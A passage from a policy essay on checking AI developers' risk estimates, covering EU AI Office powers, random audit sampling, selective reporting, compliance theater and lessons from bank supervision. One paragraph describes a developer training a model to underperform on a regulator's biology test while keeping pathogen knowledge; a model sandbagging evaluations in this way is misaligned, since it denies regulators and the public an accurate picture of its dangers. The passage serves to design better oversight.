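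The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any of these checkers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model, either directly or by appointing independent experts. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other means. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers. The AI Office could therefore test whether Aspen's evidence supports its estimate, if it had enough people with the right expertise.

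No auditor can repeat every test, but checking a modest sample may be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a filing links to 100 test results and ten of them are false. An auditor who picks five at random and checks them properly has about a 42% chance of finding at least one false result. With 20 checks, the chance rises to about 90%. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a company that knew which results were false would offer other results for checking.

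### Gaming, selective reporting and box-ticking

Once a number has consequences, people have a reason to improve the number instead of what it measures. This is often called Goodhart's law. For example, a developer could train its model to do badly on the regulator's biology test while leaving its knowledge of pathogens mostly intact.

Selective reporting is easier than falsifying results and needs no false statement. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of getting a reassuring result on a particular test by luck, a developer that runs the test five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such result (1 − 0.8^5), and can truthfully report only that one. A template could require the number of runs and the result of each, and developers could register their tests before they start, as drug companies do with trials. Both measures depend on the developer disclosing every run, so an auditor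 would need the computer logs to check.

Wasi and colleagues propose three safeguards against gaming. Developers would disclose which metric they chose and why, so that auditors could notice a convenient choice. Certifiers would withdraw a certificate if monitoring after release produced much worse results than the original tests. Outside auditors would also check the live system at random, which makes it harder to prepare for a known test.

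These proposals should work reasonably well for a hiring system that makes thousands of decisions a week. If it starts rejecting more women, the monitoring data will show it. Monitoring is much less useful for checking an estimate of catastrophic risk, because there may be no bad outcomes to observe before the catastrophe itself. Random checks are more promising, since an auditor can test the live model's filters without waiting for an attack.

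Banks provide the closest evidence of what happens when firms benefit from their own low estimates. In the EBA's latest exercise, supervisors considered almost half of the banks' estimates adequate. In several types of lending, they judged about 10–13% of the estimates unjustifiably low, while the share judged unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Honest, random errors should produce about as many low estimates as high ones. But supervisors may look harder for low estimates, and a weak model can produce one without anybody intending it.

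The Basel Committee's 2013 data show a similar pattern. Banks that made their own estimates of losses on corporate loans expected to lose an average of 33% of the loan in a default, compared with 40% at banks that used values set by regulators. The banks with their own models may have had better collateral, so this doesn't prove manipulation either. Together, the two findings suggest that a regulator should look first for estimates that are too low.

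AI developers don't currently have to hold more capital if they report a higher risk, so they have less direct reason to understate it. But a high estimate still exposes them to bad publicity, worried customers and possible restrictions on a release. If a regulator blocked every model with an estimated risk above 0.5%, many developers would probably report figures just below that. The incentive to understate risk would be weaker if the regulator used high estimates only to decide which models to inspect, though a company might still prefer to avoid an inspection.

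Box-ticking can happen without any dishonesty. Wasi and colleagues worry about "compliance theater", in which a manifest is formally complete but contains no reliable information. Regulators can also collect data without making full use of it. When the EBA asked supervisors how they had used the benchmarking results, 49% of responses indicated that they had not used them to identify new underestimates. The EBA explains that supervisors were often already dealing with the problems through other measures. That is fair, but banks still had to prepare the data. An AI regulator could limit this waste by asking for a few reference scenarios and following up every large discrepancy, instead of collecting dozens that nobody has time to read.
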